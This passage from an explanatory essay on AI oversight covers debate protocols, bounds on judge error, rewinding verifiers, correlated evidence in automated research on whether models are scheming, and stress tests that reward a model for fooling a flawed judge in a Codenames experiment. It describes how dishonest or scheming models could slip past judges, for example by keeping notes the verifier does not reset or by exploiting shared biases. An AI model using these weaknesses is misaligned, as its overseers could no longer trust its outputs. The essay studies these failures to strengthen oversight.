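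Developers can observe the questions that trained debaters ask, so they know this second distribution. But they would still have to assume that people rarely answer these questions wrongly, even though the questions may be strange ones that nobody has answered before. Error rates also depend on circumstances. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on Irving's post, objects that people err more when they are tired, rushed or manipulated, and that manipulation pushes their errors in a chosen direction.

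*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* avoids having to choose a distribution by bounding the errors of each check separately. For example, suppose a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the user checks one of the schedule's 100 requirements at random. If there is a conflict, the check has at least a 1% chance of finding it, whatever the model says. The bound comes from the random choice, so it needs no data on how often people are right about schedules.

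The user's own mistakes need a separate bound. Suppose a false claim passes each check at most half the time, and a true claim passes at least 98% of the time, whatever happened in earlier checks. Five checks then accept a false claim at most about 3% of the time and a true one at least about 90% of the time. With ten checks, these figures fall to about 0.1% and 82%, because each extra check gives any claim, true or false, another chance to fail. The method works only if the task can be split into checks with known bounds on their error rates, which is easier for a schedule than for a judgment about whether a model is safe.

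### Using a saved copy of the attacker

The attacker can't write down a list of rejected questions if there are more possible questions than anyone could list. It also can't be free to decide as the debate goes along, because it could then reject every answer it disliked and claim that it would have accepted all the others. Irving's solution is to use a saved copy of the attacker as the classifier $R$:

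1. The debaters receive the claim, and the developers save a copy of the attacker at that moment.
2. To find out whether a question is on the list, they ask the saved copy. They restore it to its original state after each question, so no decision can depend on the others.
3. They ask the copy about random questions from $\mu$ to make sure that it doesn't reject too many.
4. The debate begins, and the attacker may rewrite an answer only if the copy rejects it.

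The third step takes little effort because it needs no human answers. The developers could ask the copy 1,000 random questions and disqualify it if it rejects more than 15. A copy that rejects 1% of questions would fail this test about 5% of the time, and one that rejects 3% would almost always fail.

The copy has to recognise bad answers before the debate has explored the subject, which could be very hard. Irving considers building up the copy's decisions during the debate, but does not know how, because different branches of an argument can depend on the same question. It is also unclear what the rule guarantees for debaters with limited computing power. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), which designs a protocol for such debaters, leaves systematic human error to future work.

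*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses saved copies to question a single model that may be lying. The model first works out all the human answers that its result depends on. The verifier then restores the model to this state before each question, so it can't adjust one answer to fit another. If a false result requires more than 10% of those answers to be wrong, 44 random checks have less than a 1% chance of missing all the wrong ones.

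In a test with a simple image classifier in place of the person, the verifier typically called the classifier about 76 times to check computations that called it up to 67 million times. The guarantee fails if the model can store notes somewhere that the verifier doesn't reset. The method also checks only whether the model reports the judge's answers correctly, so it will confirm a wrong answer if the judge gives one.

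### Can anyone know ε, and which claims survive it?

The computer engineer Wei Dai raised two objections in the comments on Irving's post. One is that nobody can measure ε by experiment, because many important questions have no known answers to check people's answers against.

Irving replied that more resources sometimes produce better answers. A team of experts with plenty of time could re-examine a sample of the judge's verdicts to roughly estimate ε if $\mu$ is known. But they would miss any error they share with the judge. If they overturn 8 of 1,000 verdicts and share the judge's mistake on 20 others, ε looks like 0.8% but is 2.8%.

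Irving's other suggestion is to raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful tasks, then lower it slightly. This gives the most protection that still allows useful work, which may be less than developers need. Irving admits that the option "isn't amazing" but expects that developers will have to set many safety parameters this way.

Wei Dai also doubts that many true claims have arguments robust enough to survive. In one example, the human judge is replaced by an oracle that correctly determines whether any computer program will eventually stop. The debate is about one program, and $\mu$ covers all programs equally. The answers relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of all answers, so the attacker can rewrite every relevant answer. The defender gains nothing from the oracle and can win only by proving the claim without it.

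Irving's reply did not address this objection, which is the more serious of the two. The example with 1,000 questions is too small to show the problem. With a million equally likely questions, an ε of 1% allows 10,000 rewrites, and a majority argument would need more than 20,000 "yes" answers to withstand them. A distribution that covers everything people might ask therefore lets the attacker defeat almost any argument of ordinary length.

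*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) measures the judge's errors as a share of the questions asked during the computation, so longer arguments can tolerate more errors. In a debate, however, the debaters help choose those questions and may steer towards ones that people get wrong.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) shows which arguments are robust. Suppose a claim is true if most papers in a field are correct and support it, and the defender says two thirds do. If the claim is false, the defender must be wrong about at least a quarter of the papers it cites, so checking one at random exposes an error at least 25% of the time. If the defender instead says 50 of 99 do, a single error can change the result, and the attacker may have to check all 50 papers to find it.

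Under Li and colleagues' protocol, the defender loses if its argument is too sensitive to single errors. Supporting points can rest on further points, so an argument with five levels, where each point rests on 99 others, would require a full check of about 9.5 billion points. If every level is as robust as the two-thirds majority, about 4,700 repeated debates give a 99% chance of catching a false claim. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better on such arguments if it can only ask people questions and see their answers. They treat those answers as correct, so the protocol guards against a dishonest defender but not a mistaken judge.

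A long proof in which every step matters is fragile in this sense, even if it is correct. Chen, Kalai and Xi suggest adding redundancy by rephrasing a question or taking a majority vote of several people. That works for random errors, but UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open research problems, warns that human biases are highly correlated between judges and over time, so the extra answers may repeat the same mistake.

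### Evidence that fails together

Shared mistakes are especially dangerous when AI systems do safety research. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents studies whether the next one is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden objective. The agents' papers feed into an overall estimate of the risk. That estimate can be badly wrong even if each paper is sound on its own and no agent is trying to deceive.

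They imagine ten papers that all find the new model safe and all depend on the same theory of how models behave. Suppose the initial chance of scheming is 50%, and each paper is certain to find the model safe if it is safe, but has a 50% chance of doing so if it is scheming. Ten independent papers would lower the chance of scheming to 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and a wrong theory would lead every paper to find the model safe regardless, the chance of scheming falls only to about 9%. More papers based on the same theory can't bring it below 9%.

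Papers can share errors because the agents that wrote them have the same weights and training data, because human reviewers have the same biases, or because the whole field uses the same methods. Bowkis and colleagues note that groups of papers can depend on each other even when no two of them are correlated. For example, if you toss two coins and place a third heads up only when the first two match, any two of the coins are independent, but all three show heads a quarter of the time instead of an eighth. A measure based on pairs, like the one used earlier to count a panel's effective votes, would not detect this dependence.

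Such errors can defeat the rewriting rule. Suppose one false belief leads the judge to answer "yes" to all 25 questions in an argument when every answer should be "no". The judge is wrong on 2.5% of the 1,000 questions, but the attacker can correct only ten answers, so the false claim wins by 15 to 10. Raising ε to 1.3% would let the attacker correct 13 answers and defeat the claim, but it would also defeat every other argument that rests on 25 answers, including the true ones. If the judge's errors were independent and occurred 1% of the time, the judge would almost never make 13 errors in 25 answers.

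Debate has no ready way to handle judge errors in unknown places. Bowkis and colleagues point out that debate usually breaks a claim into steps that combine by simple logic, whereas a safety assessment has to combine probabilities that depend on each other in complicated ways. Some steps will also remain matters of judgment on which experts disagree. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice, so the remaining errors are the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

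One proposal is to have an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, so that people have fewer results to check and combine. A second agent would try to predict the original research's conclusions from the new studies alone, and its success would measure how much information they preserve. Selecting the most important existing papers would also reduce the work, but people would have to trust the agent's selection.

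### Rewarding a model for fooling the judge

Developers can look for unknown errors by giving a model a reason to find them. In an ordinary test, a model may do well only because it never came across the judge's weaknesses. A stress test adds a more reliable reference judge and rewards the model for outputs that the tested judge scores highly and the reference judge does not. One reward of this kind is

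$$r_{\text{tested}} + \alpha\,(r_{\text{tested}} - r_{\text{reference}}),$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the incentive. When the judges agree, the second term is zero and the reward is unchanged. Suppose the tested judge gives two outputs 4 points each, while the reference judge gives one 4 and the other 1. With $\alpha = 0.75$, the first earns 4 and the second 6.25, so training favours the output that exposes the disagreement.

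Researchers tried this with a simplified version of the party game Codenames. A 7-billion-parameter language model saw six good words and four bad ones and gave a one-word clue. A fixed program then guessed words in order of their similarity to the clue and stopped at the first bad word. The true score was the number of good words guessed.

The judges were short programs that estimated this score. A negligent judge ignored two of the bad words, and a biased judge underestimated how similar two of them were to the clue. The experiment compared three protocols. In the first, the judge scored the clue without further information. In consultancy, the model also listed the words it was aiming at. In critiques, a second model also pointed out bad words that the guessing program might guess first.

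| Protocol | Flaw in the judge | True score, ordinary reward | True score, α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clue alone | Negligent | 2.78 | 1.73 |
| Clue alone | Biased | 2.69 | 1.46 |
| Consultancy | Negligent | 2.70 | 2.35 |
| Consultancy | Biased | 2.76 | 2.38 |
| Critiques | Negligent | 2.95 | 2.87 |
| Critiques | Biased | 2.60 | 2.40 |

When the negligent judge saw only the clue, the incentive lowered the true score by 1.05 points, but the score the judge gave fell by just 0.22, from 4.22 to 4.00. A developer who watched only the judge's score would have missed most of the decline.

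Critiques fully made up for negligence, because the judge no longer had to look through the bad words itself. They could not remove the bias, because the judge still made the final comparison between words and got it wrong. The small drop in the last row understates the harm this bias can do. When the researchers replaced the language model with a simple search that sampled clues and kept the one with the highest reward, the same incentive cut the true score from 2.25 to 1.16.

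Passing a stress test shows that one model, with a certain amount of training, did not find a serious weakness even though it was rewarded for finding one. That is stronger evidence than a good result without the incentive, but a more capable model might still find one. The test also requires tasks that the reference judge can assess. Developers who want to apply the result to tasks that nobody can check need a reason to think that the protocol will make up for the judge's flaws in the same way on those tasks.

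The reference judge also limits what the test can find. If both judges make the same mistake, their scores agree and the model gets no extra reward for exploiting it. A reference judge that shares the tested judge's training data or human biases could therefore miss the correlated errors that are hardest to detect by other means.
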